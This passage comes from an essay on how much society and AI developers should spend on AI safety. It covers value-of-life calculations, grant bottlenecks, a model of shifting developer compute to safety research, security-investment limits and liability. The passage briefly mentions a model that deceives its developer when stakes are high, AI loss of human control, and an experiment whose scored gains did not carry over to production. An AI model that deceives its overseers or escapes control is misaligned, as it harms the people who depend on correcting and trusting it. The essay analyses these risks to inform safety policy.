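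Shulman and Thornley think the standard value of a statistical life may be too low for catastrophes. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the UK Treasury have recommended valuing deaths from cancer above accidental deaths because cancer is a worse way to die, and deaths from an engineered plague could be valued more highly for the same reason. None of these adjustments is large enough to settle how much society should spend. Raising the value of a statistical life to $15m would still leave Jones's corrected baseline at zero.

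### How much risk the money removes

Jones's weakest premise is how much spending reduces risk, because he has no data on it. In his simulations, he varies the fraction of avoidable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove from 0 to 0.99, which covers nearly every possible value. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, an Effective Altruism Forum post whose title means that spending should be over a thousand times higher, asked how much risk each dollar would remove. The commenter also worried that $100bn a year might do more harm than good, since people in the field already accuse one another of making the danger worse.

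A break-even calculation avoids some of this difficulty. One percent of US GDP is about $310bn. At $10m per death avoided, spending that much breaks even if it prevents 31,000 expected deaths. Among 340 million Americans, that means lowering each person's risk by about 0.009 percentage points, ignoring the delay before the danger arrives. If the risk of an AI catastrophe is 1%, a year of this spending would have to remove slightly less than a hundredth of that risk.

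On Jones's curve, spending $310bn reduces risk by only about 0.0035 percentage points, so it fails the test. But his curve may be too pessimistic about the first few hundred billion dollars. He set it by guessing the effect of spending $31 trillion on safety, which nobody has ever done. The early money could easily be three times as effective as the curve implies. It could also be useless if there aren't enough good researchers or worthwhile projects to fund.

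Shulman and Thornley start with a list of projects to reduce the risks from AI, nuclear war and pandemics, which they expect to cost the US government less than $400bn over a decade. They judge that these projects would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine of the people alive, this reduction would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At a low value of $7m each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting the benefit at 7% a year for ten years reduces it to $646bn, which is still well above the cost.

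Most of the money on the list goes to pandemics. AI safety and governance get up to $10bn over the decade, or $1bn a year. One percent of GDP is over 300 times that yearly amount. Both analyses rest on similar values of life, so most of the gap comes from their different assumptions about spending. Shulman and Thornley include only work they can describe and price, and they don't claim that $10bn is the maximum worth spending. Jones assumes that society could spend almost any amount and still reduce the risk further.

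Shulman and Thornley also explain why returns might fall quickly. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered germ infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak then destroys civilisation. The combined risk is 1%. Safer laboratories might halve the first chance, and better monitoring might halve the second. Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points, but once one is in place, the other removes only 0.25. In AI safety, a method that catches dangerous behaviour may likewise be worth less when better training has already prevented most of it.

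### Future generations

Jones's main results count only people alive today, partly out of caution, because the value of everyone who might ever live is so large that it can dominate the calculation. When he adds one future generation the same size as the present one, the recommended share nearly doubles, from 15.8% to 29.5%. With matching units, adding that generation raises recommended spending from zero to about 5% of GDP.

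Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should leave most of the value of future people out of this calculation. If losing all future people would be overwhelmingly bad, almost any sacrifice by people alive today is worthwhile if it slightly lowers the risk of extinction. That could justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, for example. Voters would not accept this, and many people don't share the moral premise. Of the $646bn benefit Shulman and Thornley calculate, about $517bn goes to people who are already alive, which is enough to cover the cost of the measures they list.

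They do allow for people's concern about their descendants. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year to protect humanity's long-term future, the government could spend $1.65bn a year on projects such as refuges where survivors could rebuild. This is a reasonable compromise for a democracy, although it makes the budget depend on what voters care about.

How much to spend also depends on how much future there is to protect, which is a factual question. Jones treats AI as a single danger that people either survive or don't. If similar dangers keep coming, surviving this one is worth less, because something else may kill everyone soon afterwards. Counting future generations adds most to the case for spending if the present danger is unusually high and will pass.

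### Slowing AI instead

In Jones's spending model, AI arrives on schedule whatever society does. The decision-maker chooses how much to spend on safety but cannot choose to wait. Lashkari doubts that safety spending can be separated from timing, because most proposals for reducing the danger would also affect how fast AI develops. Gans says that slowing AI dramatically is the only known way to deal with superintelligent AI, but he thinks it won't happen because AI is too valuable.

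In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked when society should continue with AI and when it should stop. He supposed that AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year but carry a one-time risk of killing everyone. The answer depends mainly on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth shrinks as people get richer. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of utility, people should accept a risk of up to 33%. If the benefit shrinks faster, as most economists would assume, the limit drops to 2% or less. The limit rises back to about 25% if AI also halves death rates by curing diseases like cancer, since people are then weighing one risk of death against another.

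Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, set a stricter limit on acceptable risk. Even if AI raised growth to 30% a year, they would develop it only if the immediate risk of extinction were below 0.28%. They then ask how much society should pay each year to make AI safe if nobody can stop it, and they call the present underinvestment "colossal".

These limits make large safety budgets look rather odd. With matching units and a starting risk of 5%, optimal spending in Jones's spending model is about 8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 3.9%. That is still above the 2% threshold for stopping in his earlier model, unless AI saves a great many lives by curing diseases. A society that accepted both models would prefer not to build the technology yet, and would pay for safety on this scale mainly because it couldn't prevent others from building it.

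Slowing AI development also costs income. If AI would raise growth from 2% to 10% a year, a year's delay leaves income about 7% lower in every later year than it would have been. "The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk", a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that extends Jones's earlier model, tested a six-month pause that lowers AI's annual risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. In most cases, people lost more from the delay than they gained in safety. The post also estimated the best length for a pause, but its author later found an error in the code for that estimate. The corrected version recommends a pause in some cases where the original did not.

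Neither option is always better. A pause is worth more if researchers would use the time to make AI much safer, and less if AI would bring large benefits soon.

### Where AI's projected value comes in

Forecasts of AI's economic value affect the right amount of safety spending in two ways. If AI makes people richer and healthier, a catastrophe would destroy a better future. If people are already richer when the danger is near, they can also give up more money without missing it much.

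In Jones's models, greater future wealth only slightly raises the value of what people stand to lose. His earlier paper values a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. If extra wealth matters less and less at the rate his spending model assumes, doubling a person's future consumption raises the value of each future year from 6 to 6.5. No amount of wealth can raise it above 7, so wealth alone adds at most a sixth to what people stand to lose. The increase could be larger if people also lived longer or there were more of them.

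The second effect is much stronger. If people's income doubles now, they value an extra dollar a quarter as much, so a year of life becomes worth 13 times their new annual consumption. Under Jones's rule, that would roughly double the share of income society should spend on safety, if nothing else changed. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2019) makes the related argument that humanity may be in special danger now because it is advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to want to spend much on safety.

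However, Lashkari points out that in studies of real behaviour, the value of a statistical life rises by only about 0.5% to 1% when income rises by 1%, whereas Jones's assumptions imply more than 2%. If the studies are right, richer people spend more dollars on safety but not a larger share of their income.

In either case, the money has to come out of what people produce now, which is another reason not to use projected value as the base. A country can't pay a researcher's salary in 2027 out of what AI might add to GDP in 2040 unless it borrows, and then it bears the loss if the forecast is wrong.

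### One percent of GDP and the developers' revenue

Jones's lowest headline figure, 1% of US GDP, is still very large relative to the AI industry. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts it at more than $310bn a year, nearly five times Anthropic's revenue of $65bn a year as of July 2026. Even 100% of one developer's revenue could not raise that much.

In recent talks Jones has used a smaller number. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), he says it is easy to justify spending a third of 1% of US GDP on safety, about $100bn a year. That is easier to defend than 8% of GDP, because each year of spending only has to lower each American's risk by about 0.003 percentage points. But $100bn is still about one and a half times Anthropic's revenue, and the $56bn from his corrected worked example is 86% of that revenue.

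Governments would have to provide much of any budget on this scale, and Jones suggests that a tax on AI chips could pay for it. *Future-proofing*, a *New York Times* column reprinted by DT Next, reports that the software engineer Stephen McAleese used databases of grants to estimate that the world spent a little over $100m in 2024 on reducing existential risk from AI. The $56bn is more than 500 times that estimate.

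## What extra safety work achieves, and whose compute should pay for it

A safety budget of $56bn a year would do little good if the field could use only $1bn of it well. How quickly returns diminish depends on what runs out first, which could be trained people, good projects, compute, or access to the models researchers need to study. Jones had to guess how effective spending is in his model, but recent grant rounds and an older surge in science funding give some evidence on this.

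### People and projects

Safety funds receive many more applications than they fund, and two UK programmes each turned down more than nine in ten. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. UK AISI's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* reports that an earlier programme received over 300 applications and made 20 grants of up to £200,000 each.

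A high rejection rate can mean that a fund ran out of money or that it ran out of good proposals. The institute shortlisted projects based on relevance, feasibility, innovation and the strength of each team, then funded about three in five of them. If the shortlist included every project worth a close look, more money would have funded at most 41 more. But a fund with £100m to spend might have shortlisted more projects.

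In 2025 Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered substantially more than its planned $40m if the applications were good enough, which suggests that money was not the main constraint. The organisation, now Coefficient Giving, expects to make about $1bn of AI grants in 2026, up from roughly $400m in published grants in 2025. One of its managers argues in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that it has too few staff to vet proposals and recruit founders for new organisations. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30m in the first year, and perhaps more than $100m. Without that hire, the manager says, the money usually goes unspent for another year.

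At those rates, a $56bn budget would need between 560 and 1,900 grantmakers. A commenter on the post put the current number at about 50.

Another commenter was unconvinced and named five established organisations that could absorb an extra $10m. The manager replied that good organisations can be short of money for several reasons. Some want other funders, some could use more money but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard, and some are waiting for staff to review them. Both sides could be right, because established groups can probably take tens of millions of dollars quickly, but spending tens of billions would require many organisations that don't exist yet.

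There are plenty of beginners to staff them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of recent posts and documents on hiring, finds that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to graduate in 2026. Experienced researchers who can supervise these beginners are much harder to find. Higher pay might attract some from universities or capability research, but it can't quickly produce researchers with ten years' experience in a field this young.

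### The NIH doubling

Between 1998 and 2003, Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, from about $13.6bn to $27bn. The number of new research grants rose by only a little over a third. Inflation and larger grants account for part of the gap, so the rest of the money wasn't necessarily wasted.

Universities had hired researchers and built laboratories expecting more money, but after 2003 the budget barely rose and inflation reduced what it could buy. Applications for research grants rose from about 24,000 in 1998 to about 46,000 in 2006, and the share that succeeded fell from 31% to 20%. The economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen concluded in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009) that the surge and subsequent slowdown caused substantial problems in the job market for researchers.

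Multi-year grants make such a slowdown worse. Suppose an agency has $100m a year and makes four-year grants worth $1m a year each. It has 100 grants running and starts 25 every year. If its budget doubles overnight, it can start 125 that year. If the budget then stays flat, it can start only 25 in each of the next three years, even though many more people trained with the extra money now want grants.

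AI safety funding could easily repeat this. Coefficient Giving's AI grants may grow two and a half times in one year, while the NIH's budget took five years to double. The Alignment Project's funding has already been stop-start. When UK AISI announced the first 60 grants, it said the next round would open that summer. But *The Alignment Project* lists applications as closed and describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to run other academic grants. A smaller budget that rises steadily for ten years may buy more safety than a large one that arrives all at once, unless the danger comes within those ten years.

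### Compute, access and AI researchers

Even a well-staffed team can run short of compute, as OpenAI's former alignment team complained. Making researchers more productive doesn't remove this limit, because their experiments still need chips. In an analysis of how much AI helps Anthropic's staff, METR (2026) guesses that researchers would need to become about 3.5 times as productive for R&D as a whole to go twice as fast.

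Researchers outside the developers also lack full access to the most capable models. OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5m for independent work "that can be pursued outside of frontier labs". A mathematician can study the theory of alignment anywhere, but testing a change to how a leading company trains its models requires that company's cooperation. More public money cannot secure this access unless developers agree to it or the law requires it.

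AI may ease the shortage of safety researchers by doing safety research itself. In an Anthropic experiment, researchers looked for ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher, as a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 100% meant the strong model reached its full ability. Two human researchers spent seven days improving four known methods and reached 23%. Nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked another five days and reached 97%. Their 800 hours of research cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

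However, The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the gains disappeared in production. The Claude copies could check their progress on an evaluation server, which gave them a clear target that safety researchers rarely have. Scoring whether a model is hiding its intentions is much harder, and a method that does well on two small models may fail on a large one. The experiment shows that AI can do some safety research cheaply, but we can't infer much from the 97% about how much safer a real product would be.

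AI will probably do more of this work over time. IFP, a Washington think tank, notes that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI R&D by 2028. In a simple forecast by METR, AI automates over 99% of those tasks by 2032. If AI agents can do most safety research, a developer can do more of it by giving the agents more compute, but it has to take that compute from other uses.

### A model of one developer's compute

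In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) works out where the compute for extra safety work should come from. The model follows one developer for 18 months, from the point where AI can automate coding to the point where it outperforms top experts. The developer initially gives 50% of its total compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Safety therefore gets 9% of research compute (5 out of 55), somewhat above Anthropic's 6%.

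Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that half of what the developer learns about safety at the 5% share needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from things like watching models in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. If *s* is that share, the speed of learning relative to the start is:

*y*(*s*) = ½ + ½ × √(*s*/5%)

Doubling safety's share to 10% therefore speeds up learning by 21%, and quadrupling it to 20% speeds it up by 50%. To learn twice as fast, the developer would have to give safety 45% of its compute, nine times the original share.

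In this model, a catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Safety knowledge reduces the hazard, which is the chance of a catastrophe in a given month if one hasn't already happened. At the 5% share, eight months of learning halves the hazard at every later stage. If *H* is the hazard added up over the whole period, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). With the starting shares, *H* is 1.39, so the chance is 75%.

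A regulator then tries to minimize the chance of catastrophe while limiting how much customers lose. In the main version, they can lose up to 11.5% of the value of the service they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. Gan assumes that this value also grows with the square root of compute, so the last chips customers get add less value than the first. Their share of compute can therefore fall by more than a fifth, from 45% to 35.2%, before they reach the limit. Moving that compute to safety raises safety's share to 14.8% and cuts the chance of catastrophe to 58%.

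### Customers or capability research

Taking compute from customers makes their service worse during the 18 months, but stronger models still arrive on schedule. If the compute comes from capability research instead, customers keep their share but the stronger models are delayed. Each percentage point moved extends the period by 0.11 months, or about three days.

The delay gives researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, but it also exposes people for longer to the dangerous models that already exist. Under Gan's main assumptions, the extra learning outweighs the longer exposure, and a point of safety compute taken from capability research removes 25% more hazard than a point taken from customers.

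Its cost depends on what happens to the chips when capability research ends. If customers can use them all, their share will rise from 35.2% to 95%, so each month of delay postpones a large improvement. If customers can't use any of the freed chips, their share will only return to 45%, and they lose much less from a delay. The table compares the sources, with customer-funded safety set to 100.

| Where one more point of safety compute comes from | Service lost | Hazard removed | Hazard removed per unit of service lost |
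|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use all its chips | 168 | 125 | 74 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use none of its chips | 94 | 125 | 133 |

Compute for extra safety work is better taken from customers if they would end up with more than 63.5% of compute after capability research finishes, and from capability research if they would end up with less. At exactly 63.5%, the two sources are equally good. Customers lose only service in this model. It has no prices, so it can't be used to determine who bears the financial cost.

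The threshold also rises as the regulator asks for more safety. When customers have already lost most of their compute, losing another chip hurts them more, so capability research becomes the better source of compute for safety. Once customers have given up about 30% of their service, slowing capability research does less harm than cutting service further, even if customers could later use every chip that the research frees.

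| Service customers may lose | Chance of catastrophe, taking compute only from customers | Also from research, if customers can later use all its chips | Also from research, if they can later use none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51% | 51% | 50% |
| 34.5% | 36% | 34% | 28% |
| 69.1% | 30% | 21% | 15% |

In all these figures, the developer can change its shares over time. Returns diminish quickly when only customers give up compute. Giving up the first 11.5% of service reduces risk by 24 points, but giving up the last 34.6% reduces it by only 6 points. Returns diminish more slowly when the compute comes from both sources.

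### Why early spending protects more

At the 11.5% limit, keeping safety at 14.8% throughout lowers the risk from 75% to 58%, but giving up the same amount of service earlier lowers it to 51%. The earlier plan starts safety with more than a third of the developer's compute, then cuts its share in stages back to 5% after about 15 months. If the starting risk is 25%, the plan lowers it to 14%. In both cases it removes just under half of the total hazard *H*.

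A much simpler plan does nearly as well. The developer gives safety about 26% of compute for the first twelve months and 5% for the last six. That reduces the risk from 75% to 52%, so most of the benefit of good timing comes from changing safety's share just once.

Early safety work helps for longer, because knowledge gained in the first month makes every later month safer. Gan also assigns three-quarters of the hazard to the second half of the capability gains, which takes only about three months. Research that starts then is too late to prevent much of the harm. Using compute for safety early also takes less away from customers, since the models are weaker and the developer has fewer chips. A third of the developer's compute in the first month is fewer chips than 5% in the last, because its total compute grows eightfold over the 18 months.

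The model assumes that learning depends on safety's share of compute rather than the number of chips, which makes early spending look better. Under this assumption, a 5% share produces as much learning in the first month as in the last, when it contains eight times as many chips. If learning instead grew with the square root of the number of chips, early spending would lose this advantage, though knowledge gained early would still provide protection for more months.

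A more doubtful assumption is that better AI speeds up capability research tenfold but doesn't speed up safety research at all. Anthropic's experiment suggests AI can help with at least some safety work. Gan calculates that the case for spending early on safety rather than on serving customers could reverse only if safety research became more than about three times as productive over the period. Someone who expects AI to speed up both kinds of research tenfold should therefore be less sure about the timing result. They might still want to spend early, since safety research includes finding out whether AI can be trusted to do it.

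### Which results depend on the assumptions

Several important inputs, including the 18-month period, the 75% risk and the 12-month limit on any delay, come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. This forecasting group, which has also proposed minimum shares of compute for safety and customers, judged that requiring developers to make a convincing safety case would lower the risk to 40%. Gan treats that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the beginning and uses it to set the assumed productivity of safety research.

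The fall from 75% to 51% therefore depends partly on a judgement that safety research works well. If safety research is only a quarter as productive and the underlying dangers are unchanged, the risk at the starting shares is 98%. Raising safety to a constant 14.5% of compute then reduces the risk to just under 97%. The calculation is useful for comparing plans, but it is not independent evidence that tripling the safety share would save lives.

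The other main inputs are Gan's assumptions, including the starting shares, the learning function, compute that doubles every six months and the square-root value of customer service. Changing the size or timing of the danger hardly affects the choice between customers and capability research. The threshold is 63.5% whether the starting risk is 5% or 90%. It stays between about 61% and 64% if the dangerous period lasts from 9 to 36 months, and barely changes if some danger continues afterwards.

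The choice is much more sensitive to how much of safety researchers' progress needs dedicated compute. If three-quarters of it needs none, the threshold rises to 75%. If nine-tenths needs none, the threshold rises to 116%, so the developer should slow capability research however many chips customers could use later. If the shortages of senior researchers and good projects are holding safety back, extra chips will achieve little, and giving researchers more time will help most. If AI agents remove those shortages, compute taken from customers becomes more useful.

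The answer can also reverse if the value of extra service to customers falls faster than it would under a square root function. The developer should then take more of the compute for safety from capability research. Gan notes that studies of demand for AI services suggest the value does fall this fast, though they cover only short-run responses to price.

The larger capability research's share of compute, the less it is delayed by losing each percentage point. Above a 64% share, taking compute from capability research sacrifices less than taking it from customers, however much customers can use. Anthropic's October 2026 registration statement implies that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of the year went on something other than paying customers. Gan concludes from these accounts that extra safety compute should come from slowing capability research. But the 73% also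 covers free users, the company's internal use and some safety work, so capability research's share could be below 64%. The evidence therefore only slightly favours taking the compute from capability research.

IFP reaches a similar recommendation by different reasoning. If automated AI research crosses a threshold of serious risk, IFP wants the government to encourage developers to move compute from the riskiest projects to safety work or to serving customers. This would make AI safer without rationing users' access to it.

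### Choosing one share in advance

A regulator may have to set a safety share before anyone knows how well safety research works. Gan tests this situation with 13 versions of the technology. In some, safety research is less productive or its lessons become less useful as models get stronger. In others, safety work also makes models more capable. The regulator has to pick one constant set of shares that customers can afford in all 13.

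The regulator's uncertainty about how productive safety research is adds very little risk. In the ten versions where safety work doesn't improve capabilities, the chosen shares leave the risk within 0.3 percentage points of what it would be under the best constant shares the regulator could have picked with full knowledge. A constant share still isn't the best policy, because at the 11.5% limit it leaves the risk nearly seven percentage points higher than spending early does.

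The loss is larger when safety work also speeds up capability research. It can reach 5.9 points at the 11.5% limit if customers can later use all the freed chips. Stronger models then arrive sooner and make up for some of the service customers lose, so the regulator could have required more safety work. Someone who has to commit to a constant share therefore gains more from knowing how strongly safety work speeds up capability research than from knowing exactly how productive that work is.

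## How much a company would spend to protect itself

A developer that cares only about profit will still pay for some safety work, because a disaster could drive away its customers and lead to lawsuits. Suppose that without any safety spending, a developer has a 10% chance of a disaster that would cost it $200bn, which is an expected loss of $20bn. Suppose also that spending *X* billion dollars on safety multiplies the risk by e^(−*X*/10), so each extra $1bn removes about 9.5% of the remaining risk.

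The company wants to keep the sum of its safety spending and its remaining expected loss as low as possible. In billions of dollars, that sum is:

*X* + 20e^(−*X*/10)

One more dollar of safety spending lowers the expected loss by 2e^(−*X*/10) dollars. The first dollar therefore saves $2, and later dollars save less. The company should stop when the next dollar saves exactly $1, which happens when e^(−*X*/10) is one half:

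*X* = 10 × ln 2 = 6.9

The company spends $6.9bn, about 35% of its expected loss, to cut the risk from 10% to 5%. Its spending and the remaining expected loss of $10bn total $16.9bn, which is $3.1bn less than if it did nothing. Halving the risk again would cost another $6.9bn but reduce the expected loss by only $5bn.

The $6.9bn covers the whole period in which the company faces the 10% risk. For the hypothetical company with revenue of $50bn a year, that is 14% of one year's revenue, or less than 3% of revenue a year if the period lasts five years.

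### The 37% limit

On this curve, if the first dollar spent saves *k* dollars, the expected loss is 10*k* billion dollars and the best amount to spend is 10 × ln(*k*) billion dollars. The company should therefore spend ln(*k*)/*k* of its expected loss. That fraction is highest when *k* is *e* (about 2.72), where it equals 1/*e*, or about 37%. If *k* is 1 or less, the company should spend nothing.

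| Cost of the disaster to the company | Expected loss with no safety spending | What the first dollar saves | Best spending | Best spending as a share of expected loss | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100bn | $10bn | $1 | $0 | 0% | 10% |
| $200bn | $20bn | $2 | $6.9bn | 35% | 5% |
| $272bn | $27.2bn | $2.72 | $10bn | 37% | 3.7% |
| $500bn | $50bn | $5 | $16.1bn | 32% | 2% |
| $1,000bn | $100bn | $10 | $23bn | 23% | 1% |

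For losses above $100bn, each doubling of the loss adds $6.9bn to the best budget. A company with more at stake should spend more, but eventually a smaller share of what it expects to lose.

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, found the same limit for companies protecting their data. They tried two formulas for how spending lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, and the second includes the exponential curve above. With either formula, a company should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss, and should often spend much less. In the simplest version of the first formula, the limit is 25%.

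Gordon and Loeb's result assumes that the company cares only about its average outcome, so it is indifferent between losing $10bn for certain and a 5% chance of losing $200bn. It also assumes that the company makes a single decision for a single period, that each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, and that there are no fixed costs. Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses because few companies would be indifferent in this way about a loss that could ruin them. A company that fears ruin should spend more than the amount their model gives, and a $200bn loss would ruin most companies.

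*Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) extended the limit to any curve on which each dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk as the previous dollar, or a smaller one. If the best level of spending is *X* and it leaves an expected loss of *R*, the last dollar saves $1, which is a fraction 1/*R* of the remaining loss. Every earlier dollar removed at least as large a fraction, so the original expected loss was at least *R*e^(*X*/*R*). Spending is therefore at most (*X*/*R*)e^(−*X*/*R*) of the original expected loss, and that expression never exceeds 1/e.

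The limit fails if later dollars remove a larger percentage of the remaining risk. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* gives examples of this that satisfy all of Gordon and Loeb's assumptions, but in which the company should spend nearly 50% of its expected loss. Relaxing a technical condition about smoothness raises that to nearly 100%. For example, suppose every dollar removes the same amount of risk, and $19bn would remove a developer's entire $20bn expected loss. The developer should spend all $19bn, or 95% of its expected loss.

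Fixed costs can also push the best level of spending above the limit. Suppose the developer must build a $3bn secure research facility before any other safety spending has an effect. Its best total spending is then $9.9bn, half of its expected loss, and its net gain from all that spending is only about $70m. If the facility cost $3.2bn, the developer would do better to spend nothing. AI safety may well have large fixed costs, since a method for controlling a model could be of little use until researchers finish it.

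The rule is even less reliable when attackers weigh their own costs and gains. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that a defender facing such attackers may do best to spend as much as the full potential loss, and that a small change in the system's vulnerability can shift the best choice from spending that much to spending nothing. Developers trying to prevent theft of their models face attackers like these.

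The 37% figure is therefore a useful rule of thumb for ordinary risks, not a ceiling on AI safety budgets. It is also a share of expected loss, so it can't be compared directly with a share of revenue or R&D spending.

### Losses that fall on other people

The $200bn in the example is only the company's own loss from the disaster. If the disaster also killed 80,000 people unconnected to the company, valuing each death at $10m would add $800bn and bring the total loss to $1 trillion. The best amount to spend for society would then be $23bn, which would cut the risk to 1%. The company would still stop at $6.9bn, which leaves the risk at 5%.

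The missing $16bn would prevent $40bn of expected harm, but the company would save only $8bn of that. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a later guide to the Gordon–Loeb model, accounts for the harm to others by applying the 37% limit to everyone's combined expected losses.

Liability law can close the gap by making companies pay for the harm they do, but only if they can afford to. If the developer expected to pay the full $800bn, it would choose to spend $23bn without further rules. But if it is worth only $200bn, it can't pay $800bn, and limited liability prevents victims from collecting the rest from its shareholders. Its owners lose the same amount whether the disaster does $200bn of damage or $1 trillion.

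Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can cause more harm than it is able to compensate (Dari Mattiacci 2003). The problem is worse for smaller companies. If a developer had only $50bn to lose, the first dollar it spent on safety would save it only 50 cents, so it would spend nothing, even though a disaster it caused would be just as bad for everyone else. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes a smaller-scale version of this problem among start-ups that sell automated legal help. They can serve thousands of people cheaply, but a systematic error could harm far more clients than they could afford to compensate.

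Bankruptcy makes safety spending slightly cheaper for the owners, because victims would have taken that money anyway if the disaster happened. With a 10% risk, a dollar spent on safety costs the owners about 90 cents, which is still more than the 50 cents it saves the smaller developer.

How much care a company takes also depends on the type of liability. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Steven Shavell showed in *The judgment proof problem* (1986) that it will take too little care whenever its assets are smaller than the harm. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes enough care pays nothing, so even one that couldn't cover all the damage may decide to be careful. This works only if courts know how much care is enough, which is hard to judge for AI because its own developers disagree.

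Governments could instead require companies to hold enough assets to pay for the harm they might cause. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that this may exclude companies that would do worthwhile work but have few assets. Also, no realistic requirement would cover a trillion-dollar disaster.

Victims also have to prove who harmed them. An attacker might have used several companies' models along with ordinary web searches, and the companies may not have records showing which model mattered. Suppose half of the developer's $200bn loss would be compensation, and victims could prove their case only half the time. The developer's expected loss would fall by a quarter, to $15bn, but its best safety spending would fall by about two-fifths, to $4.1bn.

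A company can also misjudge its own losses. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that overconfidence is common in a young industry full of start-ups, though Trout works for an AI insurance company, which has an interest in the subject. In the example, the developer would spend nothing on safety if its managers believed the starting risk was 5% instead of 10%.

### Model providers and their clients

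Many AI models reach the public through other businesses, and this may push developers to make them safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to several competing firms. In one example, the firms are travel agencies whose AI chatbots cut costs but sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancelled bookings, which damages the agencies' reputations.

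The provider first decides how much safety training to do, which helps every client, then negotiates a fee with each one. The clients compete for customers and add their own safety training, which helps only the client that does it. The formula for how training reduces the cost of accidents is mathematically the same as one of Gordon and Loeb's.

Agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximize their industry's combined profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take business from its rivals, and it ignores their losses. Suppose there are five agencies, their services are halfway between unrelated and identical, and doubling the safety data halves the avoidable cost of accidents. Tsoy's formulas then imply that each agency would want about 53% more safety data than is best for the industry's profit. Customers also gain from the competition, and when their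 gains are included, the same agencies want about 3% too little safety data.

The provider may spend too little because it has to share the gains with its clients. Suppose it charges a flat subscription and gets half the gain in each negotiation, and quadrupling its safety data makes the data twice as useful to clients. If the clients also do safety training, the provider collects only a quarter of the safety data that would maximize the industry's profit. The clients make up the difference with their own training, so accidents don't increase, but the industry pays more than necessary for the same level of safety. The clients would pay the provider to do more if they could negotiate together, but each negotiates alone.

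Making the provider legally responsible for some of its clients' existing accident costs would not change this, because in the model the provider raises its fees to cover them. Adding new liabilities increases safety spending if training can prevent most of the accidents. If most are unavoidable, the new costs can reduce safety spending by making the business less profitable.

Tsoy's model excludes catastrophes and covers only less serious errors that become rarer as training data grows. It is therefore good evidence about bad advice and offensive chatbots, but not about whether a provider would spend enough to prevent an engineered pandemic. A travel agency that uses a chatbot has no commercial reason to pay for that prevention, because the harm would not appear in its accounts as a cost of using the chatbot.

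### Whether customers already pay for safety

Some people will argue that the market already funds much of this work, because safety work that improves a product pays for itself. In Tsoy's model, clients pay higher fees for a safer model, so the provider has a reason to invest in safety even though it faces no liability or reputational damage. This argument is strong for ordinary reliability.

Commercial pressure to make models safer works best when customers suffer the harm themselves and can see which models cause less of it. A business that handles a million conversations a month will notice a fault that affects one in a thousand, because it will get about a thousand complaints. But complaints are no help in detecting a danger that has not yet caused any harm. A model that behaves well in ordinary use but would help with a cyberattack, or would deceive its developer when the stakes were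 high, could satisfy every customer for years.

Trout similarly distinguishes accidents that hurt a product's buyers from accidents that hurt strangers. Market pressure adds to the effect of liability in the first case, but much less in the second. It can even work against safety, since customers may prefer a model with weaker misuse filters if stronger ones sometimes block legitimate requests.

Work that customers pay for could still reduce the risk of a disaster as a by-product. Suppose it lowers the developer's starting risk from 10% to 7%, and further safety spending works as well as before. The first dollar of that spending now saves only $1.40, so the company cuts its budget from $6.9bn to $3.4bn. The risk ends up at 5%, the same as it would have been without the customer-funded work. The company saves about $3.6bn, but the public is no safer unless the customer-funded work brings the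 risk below 5% by itself.

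## Safety as a public good, and the effect of racing

The developer in the running example spends $6.9bn to protect itself when it faces the danger alone. In reality, several developers face the same danger, and safety research that one of them publishes is a public good that protects the others too. Each therefore has a reason to free ride by waiting for somebody else to do the research.

### Samuelson's condition

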